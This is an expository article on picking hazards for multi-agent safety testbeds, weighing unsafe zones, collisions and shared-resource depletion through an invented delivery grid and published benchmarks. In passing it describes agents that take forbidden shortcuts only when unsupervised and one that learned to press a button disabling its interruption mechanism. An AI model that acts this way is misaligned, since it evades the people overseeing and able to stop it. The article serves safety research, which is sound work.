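# Choosing Hazards for Early Multi-Agent Safety Testbeds

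## What a hazard is and what it is meant to show

A multi-agent safety testbed is a simulated environment, together with a set of measurements, that researchers use to compare how several AI agents behave when causing harm would increase their reward. An agent is any program that observes the simulation and chooses actions in it, such as a small neural network trained from scratch, a language model that reads a description of the scene, or a few hand-written rules. The testbed's hazards are the states or events that its designer declares harmful and writes code to detect. A simulated robot hurts nobody when it enters a forbidden cell, but the hazard stands in for real harm so that the agent has to choose between getting more reward and staying within a limit someone has set.

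Four simple hazards are candidates for the first version of a testbed. Agents might enter an unsafe zone, collide with one another, crowd a shared route until traffic slows (congestion), or use up a resource they all need. A designer could also skip these and start with realistic tasks. Most of the terms needed to compare these options come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards.

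### Agents, steps and rewards

An invented delivery team serves as an illustration from here on. Four agents carry parcels across an eight-by-eight grid, from a depot on the left edge to doors on the right edge. At each tick, every agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, or waits. Each agent runs on a battery, and all four recharge from one charging store, which never runs short in the base version. An agent earns 10 points for each delivery it makes. After 100 ticks the simulation stops and resets. The base version has no hazard, so agents may share a cell, pass through one another and take any amount of charge. Each candidate hazard adds one rule to this base version.

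In each step, every agent acts once, and an episode is all the steps from one reset to the next. Agents receive points as their reward, which measures how well they are doing at their task. An agent that starts loaded at the depot reaches the door straight across in seven moves and can make another delivery every fourteen moves after that. Without charging stops, it can make seven deliveries in an episode, for 70 points.

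The standard model of such a world is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* credits the idea to Shapley, and in 1994 Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, proposed it as a basis for agents that learn alongside other agents. It has four parts:

- A state s is a complete description of the simulation at one step. For the delivery team, that means every position, load and battery level, and the charge left in the store.
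- Each agent i picks an action a_i from its own set A_i. Together the picks form the joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n).
- A transition function P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′.
- A reward function r_i(s, a) pays agent i.

With four agents and five actions each, the delivery team has 5^4 = 625 joint actions at every step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action, however the agents got there. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it observes. Writing π for the policies of all the agents taken together, and r for the sum of their rewards, the team's expected total reward over an episode of H steps is

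J_R(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + r(s_1, a_1) + … + r(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}) ]

where E stands for the average over many episodes. Many papers also shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1 for each step of delay. The delivery team does without one.

Littman moved to this model because the single-agent version treats all other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. When the others also adapt, there may be no policy that is best whatever they do, because an agent's results depend on whom it plays with. Safety depends on the other agents in the same way. Three careful agents and one reckless one can produce harm that four careful agents would not, so a safety score from a multi-agent testbed applies to the group tested.

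Littman's own test case, a two-player soccer game on a four-by-five grid, also shows how much a simulation's detailed rules matter. After both players chose their moves, the program carried them out in random order, and a move into an occupied cell failed, so two players could never share a cell. A designer who wants to study collisions has to leave them possible, since otherwise the agents get credit for avoiding collisions that the simulation prevents. This is why agents in the delivery team's base version can share a cell.

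### Cost and budget

To turn a Markov game into a safety test, the designer adds a second number. A label is a true-or-false fact computed from the simulation's state, such as "agent 2 is in the zone". A cost c(s, a) converts labels into a number that is zero when nothing bad happens and positive when something does, and the designer keeps it separate from the reward. The budget d is the most cost that agents may incur in an episode. If J_C(π) is the expected total cost, defined exactly as J_R is but with c in place of r, the constrained Markov game asks agents to

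maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Suppose each step on which a label is true has a cost of 1, and the limit d on average cost per episode is 3. The team should then deliver as many parcels as it can while averaging no more than three of these steps per episode. If d is 0, the label should never be true. Constrained behaviour means pursuing the task within the limit even when exceeding it would earn more reward.

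A team can keep its expected cost within budget and still far exceed the budget in some episodes. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs a small problem in which the best policy under an expected budget B has a cost of 2B in a quarter of all episodes. The excess grows if the unlucky event is made rarer and more costly. When the event has a 1 per cent chance, the same construction produces a cost of 51B in one episode out of 200. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe stricter alternatives, including a limit that must hold at every step and a cap on the probability of ever reaching a failure state. They note that limits at every step are much harder to learn, and that in practice many systems enforce them with an outside mechanism such as a shield, which blocks or replaces dangerous actions.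 For a first testbed, the average is a reasonable target, provided the designer also reports the share of episodes that went over budget.

Researchers disagree about whether each agent should have its own cost or the whole team should share one. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, a suite of simulated robots, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give every agent its own cost functions and thresholds, while all agents share one reward. Each cost depends on the state and that agent's own action. (They use "hazards" more narrowly, for risky areas on the floor.) In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) give the whole team one budget and one cost, which depends on the joint action, and *Co2PO* (2026) does the same. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) gives agents individual rewards but a common cost. It leaves the more challenging case, in which costs differ between agents,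 to future work.

The choice between per-agent and team costs determines which safety rules a designer can write down. Some rules are joint constraints, which depend on what several agents do together. If two agents step into the same empty cell at the same moment, neither move is harmful on its own, so a cost computed only from the current state and one agent's action cannot register the collision as it happens. A team cost can, but it doesn't record which agent did what. Shared charging raises a similar problem. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) gives, as a standard case, vehicles that plan their routes independently but share depot capacity or charging infrastructure. For the delivery team, it is sensible to record a cost for each agent wherever the event allows it, add these into a team cost, and set the budget on the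 total.

### The hidden score in AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known precedent for small, deliberately simple safety tests, though it involves only one agent. It presents a suite of environments built at the AI company DeepMind, each on a grid of at most ten by ten cells. The agent moves one cell at a time and generally loses 1 point per step. In several environments, it gains 50 points for reaching a goal cell, which ends the episode. No episode lasts more than 100 steps. A plain-language account, *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), describes nine environments, each with two scoring rules. The agent sees the reward but never sees the separate performance function, which measures what the designers actually wanted, the task done safely.

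The reward and the performance function differ in an environment where a box blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can retrieve it. A route two steps longer pushes it sideways, where the agent could still push it back. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up, but the performance function deducts 10 points if it is in a corner. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) lists the scores for both routes. The bottom row and last column of the table follow from the environment's rules.

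| Behaviour | Visible reward | Hidden performance | Cost, if recorded separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box sideways and reaches the goal | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| Pushes the box into the corner and reaches the goal | 45 | 35 | 10 |
| Leaves the box alone and never reaches the goal | −100 | −100 | 0 |

The hidden function combines task performance and safety into one number, so an agent that does nothing ranks below one that wrecks something on its way to the goal. Leike and colleagues point this out and defend it, because they wanted the function to represent everything the designer cares about. If cost is measured separately, the idle agent gets a perfect cost score, and only its reward shows that it never attempted the task. A testbed for constrained behaviour therefore needs both measures, and cost should not be interpreted without reward.

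AI Safety Gridworlds uses simple environments because they keep the learning problem easy and limit the number of other things that could explain a result. It also describes them as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that misbehaves on a ten-by-ten grid is unlikely to behave safely in a real setting that is far harder to test. Failing such a check is informative, but passing is only weak evidence of safety, as one of the paper's own experiments shows. In that experiment, a cell on the direct route freezes the agent for the rest of the episode half the time, and a button off the route disables that mechanism. The designers wanted the agent to ignore the button. Of the two learning algorithms trained, A2C learned to press it and Rainbow ignored it, yet according to the paper neither had a built-in mechanism for dealing with such problems.

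*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) left multi-agent problems out of its suite because they had proved "more difficult to specify" as gridworlds, not because they were unimportant. *TanksWorld* (2020), which introduced a simulated tank battle for safety research, listed the suite's minimalism and its single AI-controlled entity as limitations. *Biologically and economically aligned multi-objective multi-agent AI safety benchmarks* (2024) extends the original code to environments with several agents and randomizes the maps, which were fixed in the originals. But an environment with four agents needs a rule for deciding which of them pushed a box, which a single-agent gridworld does not.

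Gallego ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on five of these small grid environments. In the box environment, both typically took the corner route when told only about the task, even when prompted to reason step by step. Gallego then gave the models one bit of feedback at each step, a warning if the action had been dangerous, and let them write themselves rules between rounds. Within three rounds, both typically chose the sideways push and gave up the two points. Gallego states the aim as maximising visible reward subject to an expected total of zero warnings, which is a constrained problem with a budget of zero and warnings in place of the hidden function. The experiment used only three random seeds per condition, but it shows that a very simple environment can still separate safe from unsafe behaviour in a language model. The difference here came from information, since nothing in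 the original instructions indicated that the box mattered.

### Five tests for a first hazard

The following criteria are proposed here for choosing a first hazard and do not come from a published standard. A good first hazard is:

1. Visible. A person watching a replay can see where it is and when harm occurs, and so can the agents.
2. Detectable. Code can compute its label exactly from the simulation's state.
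3. Tempting. Agents earn more by ignoring it.
4. Avoidable. A safe way to do the task exists.
5. Attributable. The record shows which agent caused each harm.

The agents, as well as the audience, must be able to see the hazard, because the testbed is meant to show whether they hold back. Leike and colleagues concede that judging an agent by a function it cannot see may look unfair, but they defend the practice because real reward functions are often incomplete in this way. That is a good reason when testing whether an agent can work out what its designers meant, but it doesn't justify hiding the hazard in a test of restraint, since an agent that never knew about the box can't have chosen not to protect it.

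Detecting a hazard exactly is easy on a grid but quickly gets hard elsewhere. One of the original gridworlds surrounds the agent with water and computes its distance to the nearest water cell from the state alone, but there is no such formula for "driving recklessly". Errors in labelling the hazard distort the measurement, and they also distort the agents' behaviour if the agents receive the label as feedback. Gallego tested this by adding false warnings on harmless steps. In the box environment, a 10 per cent rate of false alarms lowered the hidden score from 43 back to 35, the score of the corner route. Two other environments showed no loss even when half of all harmless steps drew a warning. The difference seems to depend on how clearly the dangerous action stands out from ordinary movement, which is another reason to begin with a plain hazard.

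Temptation is the extra reward an agent can get by ignoring the hazard, and a designer should calculate it. In the box environment it is 2 points. In a third gridworld, where a forbidden tile offers a short cut and using it is punished only when a supervisor is present, it is 47 − 41 = 6 points on unsupervised episodes. It is much larger in the off-switch environment. An agent that presses the button scores 38, while one that leaves it alone scores 42 if it gets through and −100 if it freezes, an average of −29, so pressing is worth 67 points. An agent that resists a temptation of 2 points may not resist one of 67. Temptation is easy to adjust in the delivery team environment. A rule that lengthens every crossing from seven moves to nine cuts an agent's deliveries from seven to six, which makes the temptation 10 points, and a longer detour raises it.

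Kushwaha and colleagues assume that at least one policy satisfies the constraints, as does most of the theory. With several agents, this assumption is worth checking, because a detour that one agent can use freely may not have room for four, and a route that is safe while the others wait may be unsafe when they move. If no policy can deliver parcels within the budget, the team can avoid harm only by staying at the depot. The easiest check is to write a policy by hand that meets the budget while delivering parcels, and to run it before adding any learning agents. Its score also gives a baseline for later results.

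Multi-agent testbeds have the most trouble with attribution. Zheng and colleagues describe three warehouse robots carrying a large payload that hits an obstacle. To clear it, one robot should have pushed upwards while the other two kept going. Blaming all three equally leads the other two to change actions that were correct, and the team ends in deadlock. Zheng and colleagues instead calculate how much each robot's actions influenced the violation and divide the blame in proportion. In their payload task, this raised the rate of successes without a violation to between 1.6 and 5.1 times that of other constrained methods. But the calculation needs a simulation with differentiable physics, which a grid where agents jump from cell to cell doesn't have. The designer of a simple testbed therefore has to choose a hazard for which the record shows which agent was responsible, or set a rule for sharing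 blame and accept that the results depend on it.

These tests conflict because harms that require four agents tend to be ones for which no particular agent is to blame. The harms that are easiest to attribute to an agent, such as entering a marked cell, are ones that a single agent could cause alone, so a testbed built only on them would hardly need four.

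## The case for starting with unsafe zones and collisions

A single agent can enter an unsafe zone, while a collision involves two agents and raises the problem of blame in its simplest form. The best argument for starting with these hazards is that both can be detected from positions alone. A program that knows where every agent stood before and after a tick can work out whether either hazard occurred, without estimates or judgement. For the delivery team, that means four zone look-ups and six comparisons between pairs of agents per tick, or a thousand checks in an episode. Anyone watching the replay can see if the code gets one wrong.

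Both hazards are also easy to specify formally. "No agent is ever in the zone" is a complete rule, and so is "reach the door without entering the zone", which researchers call a reach-avoid property. The *MASA Safe RL Docs* describe an early-stage software library that covers both kinds of rule, as well as cost budgets and limits on the probability of harm. A designer can therefore start with a budget and later set a stricter rule without redefining the hazard.

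### Unsafe zones

To add a zone to the delivery grid, give each agent its own row (2, 4, 6 or 8), with a loading cell at the left end and a door at the right. Mark the two middle cells of each of these rows as unsafe, and leave the rows between them clear. The label for agent i at tick t is

z_i(t) = 1 if agent i's cell is in the zone, and 0 otherwise,

and the team's cost for that tick is z_1(t) + z_2(t) + z_3(t) + z_4(t).

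An agent can avoid the zone by stepping into the clear row above, passing the two unsafe cells and stepping back. This detour adds two moves per crossing, so the agent makes one fewer delivery per episode. Leaving aside charging stops, four agents that take the detour earn 240 points with a team cost of 0. Four agents that drive straight through earn 280 points, but each spends 28 ticks in the zone, for a team cost of 112.

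This zone passes all five tests. Coloured cells make it visible, a look-up detects it, and the temptation is 10 points per agent. Each agent has a clear row to itself, so all four can take the detour at once. The record of positions shows who went in.

On a grid, an agent is either in an unsafe cell or not. Simulators with continuous movement can also charge by depth. In Safety-Gymnasium, an agent incurs a cost once it is within a set distance of a hazard's centre, and the cost grows as it gets closer. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a fast 3D benchmark for single simulated robots, use the formula

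c = k · max(0, 1 − d/r)

for round hazards, where d is the agent's distance from the centre, r is the hazard's radius and k sets the scale. With k = 1, a step at the very centre costs 1, and a step a tenth of the way in costs 0.1. Ten steps along the rim therefore cost the same as one step at the centre, whereas a yes-or-no cost would be 10 for the rim and 1 for the centre. One of the CRAX tasks squares the depth, which brings the cost of a step a tenth of the way in down to 0.01.

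Ji and colleagues favour graded costs. They criticise Safety Gym, the OpenAI suite they extended, for reducing every cost to 0 or 1 by default, which discards information such as how hard a robot hit a vase. This is a good argument for helping an agent learn, since a graded cost also indicates the way out of a zone, but a weaker one for measuring restraint, because under graded costs an agent could stay just inside the edge of a zone for most of an episode and still finish within its budget. For a first testbed, a yes-or-no cost is easier to interpret, since the total is the number of ticks spent in the zone, and the designer can log depth separately.

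CRAX also shows why a designer should measure temptation before relying on it. In one episode of a task where a robot moves between goals, PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignored costs here, cut straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals. CRPO, which switches to reducing cost whenever its estimate exceeds the limit, went around most of the hazards and still reached 31. In two other tasks, at the easiest level, PPO stayed within the cost limit of 25 even though it ignored costs, so low cost in those tasks isn't evidence of restraint. A different unconstrained algorithm exceeded the cost limit in one of them, where a humanoid robot has to stay below a set height. It is therefore worth running more than one reward-only learner before concluding whether a hazard is tempting.

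### The zone as a control

An unsafe zone makes a good control because one agent can violate or respect it alone. The designer trains one agent on a map, then four on the same map, and compares how often each agent enters the zone. If the lone agent enters, poor coordination cannot be the cause. The agent may not have learned the rule or the detour, or it may have entered to gain the extra 10 points.

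If an agent avoids the unsafe zone when alone but enters it when other agents are present, the other agents caused the difference. They cannot have blocked its way in the layout above, because every agent has its own detour. That leaves training as the explanation. When four agents learn together from a shared reward or a shared budget, it may be harder for them to learn which of them raised the cost. Collisions don't allow this comparison, because removing the other agents also removes the hazard.

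Such pairs already exist. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, a robot drives past unsafe zones to reach a goal, and Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* describes a similar task for two robots, each with a goal of its own colour.

### Three ways to collide on a grid

Collisions need more careful definition than zones. Write p_i(t) for the cell that agent i occupies after tick t. On the delivery grid, agents i and j can collide in three ways:

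- Same cell. Both move, from different cells, into one cell: p_i(t+1) = p_j(t+1).
- Swap. Two neighbours change places: p_i(t+1) = p_j(t) and p_j(t+1) = p_i(t).
- Moving into a stopped agent. Agent j waits and agent i steps into its cell: p_i(t+1) = p_j(t+1) = p_j(t).

The swap is easy to leave out because the agents never share a cell at the end of a tick. Suppose two agents start at opposite ends of one row and drive towards each other. After three moves they are in columns 4 and 5, and on the fourth they pass through each other. Code that checks only for shared cells would miss this crash, and any other head-on crash between agents that start an odd number of moves apart. Spectators can also miss a swap if the replay draws all agents alike, because two agents that change places look like two agents standing still. The display therefore needs numbers or arrows.

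Collisions can also fail the temptation test without anyone noticing. An agent working at full speed makes its seventh delivery on tick 91, with nine ticks to spare. It can stop for other agents nine times and still earn 70 points, so those waits don't lower its score. If the episode ended at tick 91, a single wait would lose the agent a delivery. If the reward shrank as time passed, every wait would lower its score.

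Agents can usually avoid collisions, but not in the same way they avoid unsafe zones. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents take longer paths around high-cost regions and wait to avoid one another. A testbed with both hazards therefore requires agents to accept both longer paths and delays, although traffic can stop entirely if all the agents wait for each other.

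The main weakness of collisions as a hazard is that they are hard to attribute to one agent. When two agents move into the same cell or swap cells, their actions are symmetrical, so there is no reason in the record to blame one more than the other. When one agent stood still, blaming the one that moved is still a convention, though it seems natural. For example, agent 1 may have been safely following agent 2 along a row for several ticks when agent 2 stopped without warning.

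The rule for sharing blame also changes the total cost. MASA-Safe-RL's *Multi-Agent CMG* works through a round in which two players both go straight on and crash. The crash label is true for both, so each has a cost of 1.0, which is within their individual budgets of 1.0. Their shared cost is 2.0, which exceeds their shared budget of 1.5. To make the team cost equal the number of crashes, a designer could assign each agent a cost of 0.5 for a same-cell collision or a swap, and assign a cost of 1 to an agent that moves into a stopped one.

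### How the simulator's rules assign blame

These definitions assume that all agents move at once. Code normally runs one instruction at a time, so the simulator needs a rule for resolving simultaneous moves, and that rule affects what counts as a collision and who gets the blame. *MatrixWorld* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem with a grid game in which pursuers chase evaders.

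Sun and colleagues take four kinds of conflict from research on path planning: same-cell conflicts, swaps, following conflicts (one agent enters a cell as another leaves it), and cycle conflicts (several agents move around a loop, each into the next one's cell). MatrixWorld forbids same-cell conflicts and swaps but allows following and cycles, because agents that move simultaneously don't touch in either case.

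If a simulator moves the delivery team's agents one at a time, the order can determine whether the same joint action causes a collision and which agent is at fault. Suppose agent 2 drives forward and agent 1 follows it into the cell it is leaving. There is no collision if the program moves agent 2 first, but if it moves agent 1 first, agent 2 is still in the cell and the program records a collision that is agent 1's fault. Or suppose both agents head for the same empty cell. The agent moved first is already there when the other arrives, so it appears to have been stationary when it was hit. If agent 1 always moves first, it is never at fault in these collisions. Sun and colleagues warn of such biased collision handling, and note that several popular multi-agent environments resolve collisions without giving the agents any feedback about them.

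MatrixWorld also makes the designer choose what a collision does. There are three possible outcomes, which the game combines into nine versions:

| Outcome of a collision | Example in MatrixWorld | Effect in the delivery team |
|---|---|---|
| The agents disappear | Vehicles crash | Each loses all its later deliveries |
| They reach the cell and carry on | Some existing multi-agent environments | No reward lost |
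| They bounce back to where they were | Bumper cars | Each loses a tick |

The most realistic collision outcome may be the least useful for testing restraint. If a crash removes both agents, even an agent that cares only about its own deliveries has a strong reason to avoid it, so there is no temptation to resist. Making the agents bounce back has a similar but smaller effect. It also means that the collision doesn't show in the agents' positions, so the code has to compute the label from the moves they attempted. Letting agents share the cell and carry on is physically absurd, but the harm then counts only in the cost, where the designer can measure it, and not in the reward. The delivery team's base version uses this rule.

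Sun and colleagues blame an agent for hitting an obstacle, and blame both agents when teammates collide. When opponents collide, only one may have intended it, so Sun and colleagues leave blame to be decided for each game.

Continuous simulators also need a rule for resolving collisions. *CAMAR* (Pshenitsyn, Panov and Skrynnik, 2025) represents every object as a circle. Two circles collide when their centres are closer than a minimum distance, and a repulsive force that grows smoothly with the overlap then pushes them apart. Detecting a collision takes a single distance calculation. But the force acts equally on both agents, regardless of which one steered into the other, so assigning blame would require checking their velocities.

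A testbed can also omit a collision rule altogether. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation for its two-robot task, the robots must avoid colliding with each other. But the cost table for the middle level lists only eight hazards, the table for the hardest level lists ten hazards and ten vases, and neither includes a cost for hitting the other robot. A researcher who read only the description might take a low cost as evidence that the robots had kept apart.

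### From Safety-Gymnasium to CRAX and LaMaSafe

Designers can borrow unsafe zones from well-established benchmarks, but few of these include collisions between agents. In 2023, Ji and colleagues listed six constraints in Safety-Gymnasium: a speed limit, pillars (solid obstacles), hazards (unsafe areas on the floor), "sigwalls" (boundaries that the robot must not cross), vases (fragile objects) and "gremlins" (moving objects). Gremlins are the most like another agent, but they are part of the environment and have no task of their own.

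CRAX, released in June 2026, took its navigation and speed tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and added new ones. Tomilin and colleagues group its costs into five types:

- Hazard constraints charge for hitting a solid obstacle or entering an unsafe region.
- Velocity constraints charge for exceeding a speed limit.
- Height constraints charge for rising above a ceiling, by an amount that grows with the excess.
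- Contact constraints charge when a restricted limb touches the ground.
- Boundary constraints charge for leaving the permitted area.

The hazard and boundary types closely resemble the zone on the delivery grid, while the other types concern how a body moves. Every CRAX task has a single agent, and Tomilin and colleagues leave multi-agent methods to future work.

Safety-Gymnasium includes multi-agent tasks, but Ji and colleagues published multi-agent results only for eight speed-limit tasks, in which several agents control different joints of one body. In one of them, two agents each drive half of a four-legged robot. A multi-agent algorithm that ignored safety cost incurred almost 36 times the permitted amount, and a constrained version reduced this to zero while keeping 57 per cent of the reward. The agents clearly had an incentive to break the speed limit, and they had to cooperate to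 stay within it. But two halves of one robot can't crash into each other, and neither can enter a zone without the other. Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* also lists tasks that limit the joints of robot hands and a scenario based on automated warehouses.

LaMaSafe is closer to what a first testbed needs, because its tasks combine zones and collisions and always have more than one agent. Wang, Fang and colleagues built it to test whether agents can follow safety rules written in ordinary language (*Safe Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, 2024). At the start of each episode, the agents receive a rule such as "do not pass through the lava area".

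LaMaSafe has two environments. In LaMaSafe-Grid, each agent looks for its own ball in a grid world with patches of lava, water and grass. A ball is worth 3 points at the start of the episode and a tenth of that at the end, so every wait or detour lowers the agent's score. An agent receives a cost of 1 for each step on forbidden ground and 1 for each step in which it shares a cell with another agent. Two agents that swap cells don't count as colliding. In LaMaSafe-Goal, simulated robots drive to a series of targets on a plane with blue circles as hazards. Two robots count as colliding when their centres are less than a metre apart.

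One of the grid layouts is particularly good for testing unsafe zones. Lava fills the whole map except for a single winding safe path for each agent. Agents must keep to their paths if the rule forbids lava but can go anywhere if it forbids something else. The map can therefore show whether agents respond to the rule or have only learned to avoid lava. However, all 83 rules that Wang and colleagues list for the grid environment are rewordings of a single rule, which permits lava and grass, forbids water and warns against hitting other robots, so an agent could do well on them without being able to tell one rule from another.

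### What SMALL achieved

The method that Wang and colleagues tested on LaMaSafe is called SMALL. It trains agents without ever showing them the true cost. A language model first shortens the written rule. A smaller language model then converts the rule, and a text description of each agent's surroundings, into lists of numbers, and the program calculates how similar the two lists are. Another query asks a language model whether the agent has broken the rule, yes or no. The predicted cost for agent i is

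ĉ_i = v_i · s_i

where v_i is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and s_i is the similarity. The agents then learn to earn reward while keeping the predicted cost down.

The versions that used SMALL generally earned slightly less reward than two standard multi-agent algorithms and broke the rules far less often, including when the number of robots rose from two to four. This comparison is not very demanding, because the standard algorithms received the rule in encoded form but no cost for breaking it. SMALL's costs were similar to or slightly worse than those of algorithms trained on the true cost, which is a harder comparison. This suggests that its predictions were good enough to train on.

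In a test that removed parts of the method one by one, the full version of SMALL earned a reward of 11.62 with a cost of 5.82. Removing the yes-or-no answer lowered the cost to 4.78 and the reward to 5.12. Judged by cost alone, the reduced version would have looked safer, even though its agents earned less than half the reward.

These results warrant caution for several reasons. For LaMaSafe-Goal, the reported cost counts only contacts with hazards, so those experiments provide evidence about unsafe zones but not about collisions between robots. Each average comes from three training runs. On the CRAX tasks, Tomilin and colleagues found that three runs left a margin of error of about 40 per cent of the average score, while five runs reduced it to 22 per cent. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) also acknowledge that SMALL offers no formal safety guarantees.

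SMALL still shows that simple hazards have a practical advantage, which is that they make a language model's judgement easier to check. Wang and colleagues could compare the model's judgement with the right answer, which they computed with a few lines of code. With a rule such as "drive considerately", they could only have compared one model's judgement with another's.

The four benchmarks overlap only partly:

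| Benchmark | Zones | Collisions | Several agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, by Ji and colleagues | Hazards, boundaries | Pillars, vases, moving objects | In some tasks |
| MatrixWorld, by Sun and colleagues | None | Obstacles, teammates, opponents | Yes |
| LaMaSafe, by Wang and colleagues | Lava, water, grass, blue circles | Other agents | Yes |
| CRAX, by Tomilin and colleagues | Hazard regions, boundaries | Solid obstacles | No |

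### Do these hazards test anything social?

A sceptic could reply that these hazards are precisely defined but less relevant to multi-agent safety. Unsafe zones don't test social behaviour, since an agent can stay out of them while ignoring every other agent. Collisions do involve other agents, but avoiding them is mostly a matter of predicting where the others will go and steering well. On this view, a testbed with these two hazards would measure only obedience and navigation skill.

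The objection is right about the zone as described so far, which is useful as a control because it has no social effects. But a small change to the map makes the zone social: the agents in rows 2 and 4 have to share row 3 as their detour. If both turn off at the last moment, they step into the same cell on the third tick and collide, unless one of them waits. With the detour, the sixth delivery comes on tick 99, so an agent has one tick to spare and loses 10 points if it waits twice. It could also save time by cutting through the zone, and that choice depends partly on how the other agent behaves. Comparing an agent's behaviour on this map with and without a partner measures how much the partner matters.

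The complaint about skill applies more strongly to collisions. Agents on a grid jump from cell to cell, so they don't need to brake or steer well, but they still have to predict where others will go because everyone moves at once. Sun and colleagues trained 20 pursuers to catch 5 evaders, with four pursuers needed to surround each one. A capture earned 10 points and a collision lost 12. After more than a thousand rounds of training, the pursuers were much better at catching evaders, but they also got into more conflicts with one another, and collisions never disappeared.

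That result could mean that the pursuers couldn't predict one another at close quarters, or that they took risks worth taking. A move that is certain to bring a capture and has a probability p of causing a collision has an expected reward of 10 − 12p, which is positive as long as p is below five in six. Risking a collision can therefore be the better policy even though the penalty is larger than the reward for a capture, so the experiment can't show whether the pursuers lacked skill or restraint.

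Making prediction easy lets a testbed separate collisions an agent fails to foresee from those it could avoid but doesn't. The designer could show each agent the others' next moves, or replace the others with scripts that always drive straight ahead. An agent that learns to avoid these predictable partners but crashes into trained ones has trouble predicting the trained ones. If an agent keeps driving into a partner whose next move it can see, but avoids the same partner when collisions reduce its reward, it can avoid the harm but doesn't when causing it earns more reward.

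Collisions also involve a conflict of interest that skill can't remove. When two agents need the same cell at the same time, one has to give way, and if each has its own reward, each would prefer the other to do it. Agents that predict each other perfectly can foresee the crash, but that doesn't settle which of them should wait a tick. Sun and colleagues attribute collisions between teammates to conflicts of this kind.

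Still, agents give up little to avoid these hazards, and the harm is brief. Once an agent leaves the unsafe zone, its violation doesn't carry over to the next tick, and a collision ends when the agents move apart. A team could pass both tests without any agent having to leave something for the others to use later.

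## The case for starting with resource depletion

A testbed can only show whether agents leave something for one another if it contains something they can use up. The simplest candidate is a shared stock that renews itself, such as the fish in a lake. It can supply everyone indefinitely if the group takes no more than grows back. One agent can take a little extra without hurting anybody, but if several agents take extra, or one keeps doing it, they eventually hurt the whole group, including the agents that held back. Agents that share a computing budget are in a similar position.

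### A store that doubles

The delivery team's charging store becomes a hazard once it can run dry. Suppose it holds at most 100 units. In each round, every agent draws some charge, and whatever is left then doubles, up to the maximum of 100. Each unit of charge is worth one point in deliveries. The team also gains a fifth agent, so that the numbers match GovSim, a test of language-model agents that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. If S_t is the stock at the start of round t and H_t is the team's total draw, then

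S_{t+1} = min(100, 2 · (S_t − H_t)).

The team can draw 50 units from a full store, or 10 per agent, and the store will be full again in the next round. The table shows the stock at the start of each round for three teams. If total requests exceed the stock, the agents split it in proportion to their requests.

| Round | All five take 10 | All five take 12 | Four take 10, one takes 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
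| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 80 | 92 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 (60 requested) | 76 |
| 4 | 100 | 0 | 44 (54 requested) |
| 5 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

If each agent takes 10 per round, the store lasts indefinitely. If each takes 12, it runs out in round three, and if one agent takes 14, it runs out in round four.

No single draw in these records looks like a violation. Taking 12 units is harmless if the other four agents take 9 each, because the store still refills. When everyone takes 12, all the agents get their full requests in the first two rounds and have 24 points each, against 20 on the careful team. They still lead 32 to 30 after round three, but then their income stops. Code that checks one agent's action at a time, as the zone label does, would flag nothing in any round.

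It is also hard to say afterwards who caused the collapse. A natural test is to ask whether the store would have survived if a particular agent had behaved properly. When all five agents take 12, the store would still have run out in round three if just one of them had taken 10 instead, so by this test nobody is to blame, even though together they emptied it. The test does work when one agent takes 14 and the rest take 10, because the store would have lasted if that agent had also taken 10.

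### Three ways to charge for depletion

The designer has to decide which event carries the cost. There are at least three options, and they differ in how early the cost appears and whom it falls on:

| Cost of 1 for | Everyone takes 12 | One agent takes 14 | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The store running out | Round 3 | Round 4 | The team |
| A round that starts with fewer than 90 units | From round 2 | From round 3 | The team |
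| An agent drawing more than 10 units | From round 1, all five | From round 1, one agent | The agent |

If only collapse is penalized, nobody can dispute the harm. But the penalty comes too late to act on, and in a two-round episode the team that takes 12 would get a perfect score. The penalty also doesn't show which agents were responsible. All five draw on the store in the round when it fails, so blaming whoever drew last would blame agents that never took more than their 10 units.

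A threshold of 90 on the stock gives the team time to recover. When the stock is down to 80, the agents can refill it by taking 6 units each for one round. With a threshold of 50, the cost would first appear in the same round as the collapse. Because the stock is a single number, a low stock counts against every agent equally, so this cost needs a team budget.

Only the penalty for exceeding a fair share identifies an individual agent, and it does so immediately. However, it punishes agents for breaking a convention, even when they cause no harm. For example, an agent that takes 14 while the others take 9 is penalized even if the store refills completely. An equal split may also be the wrong convention if some agents have longer routes and need more charge.

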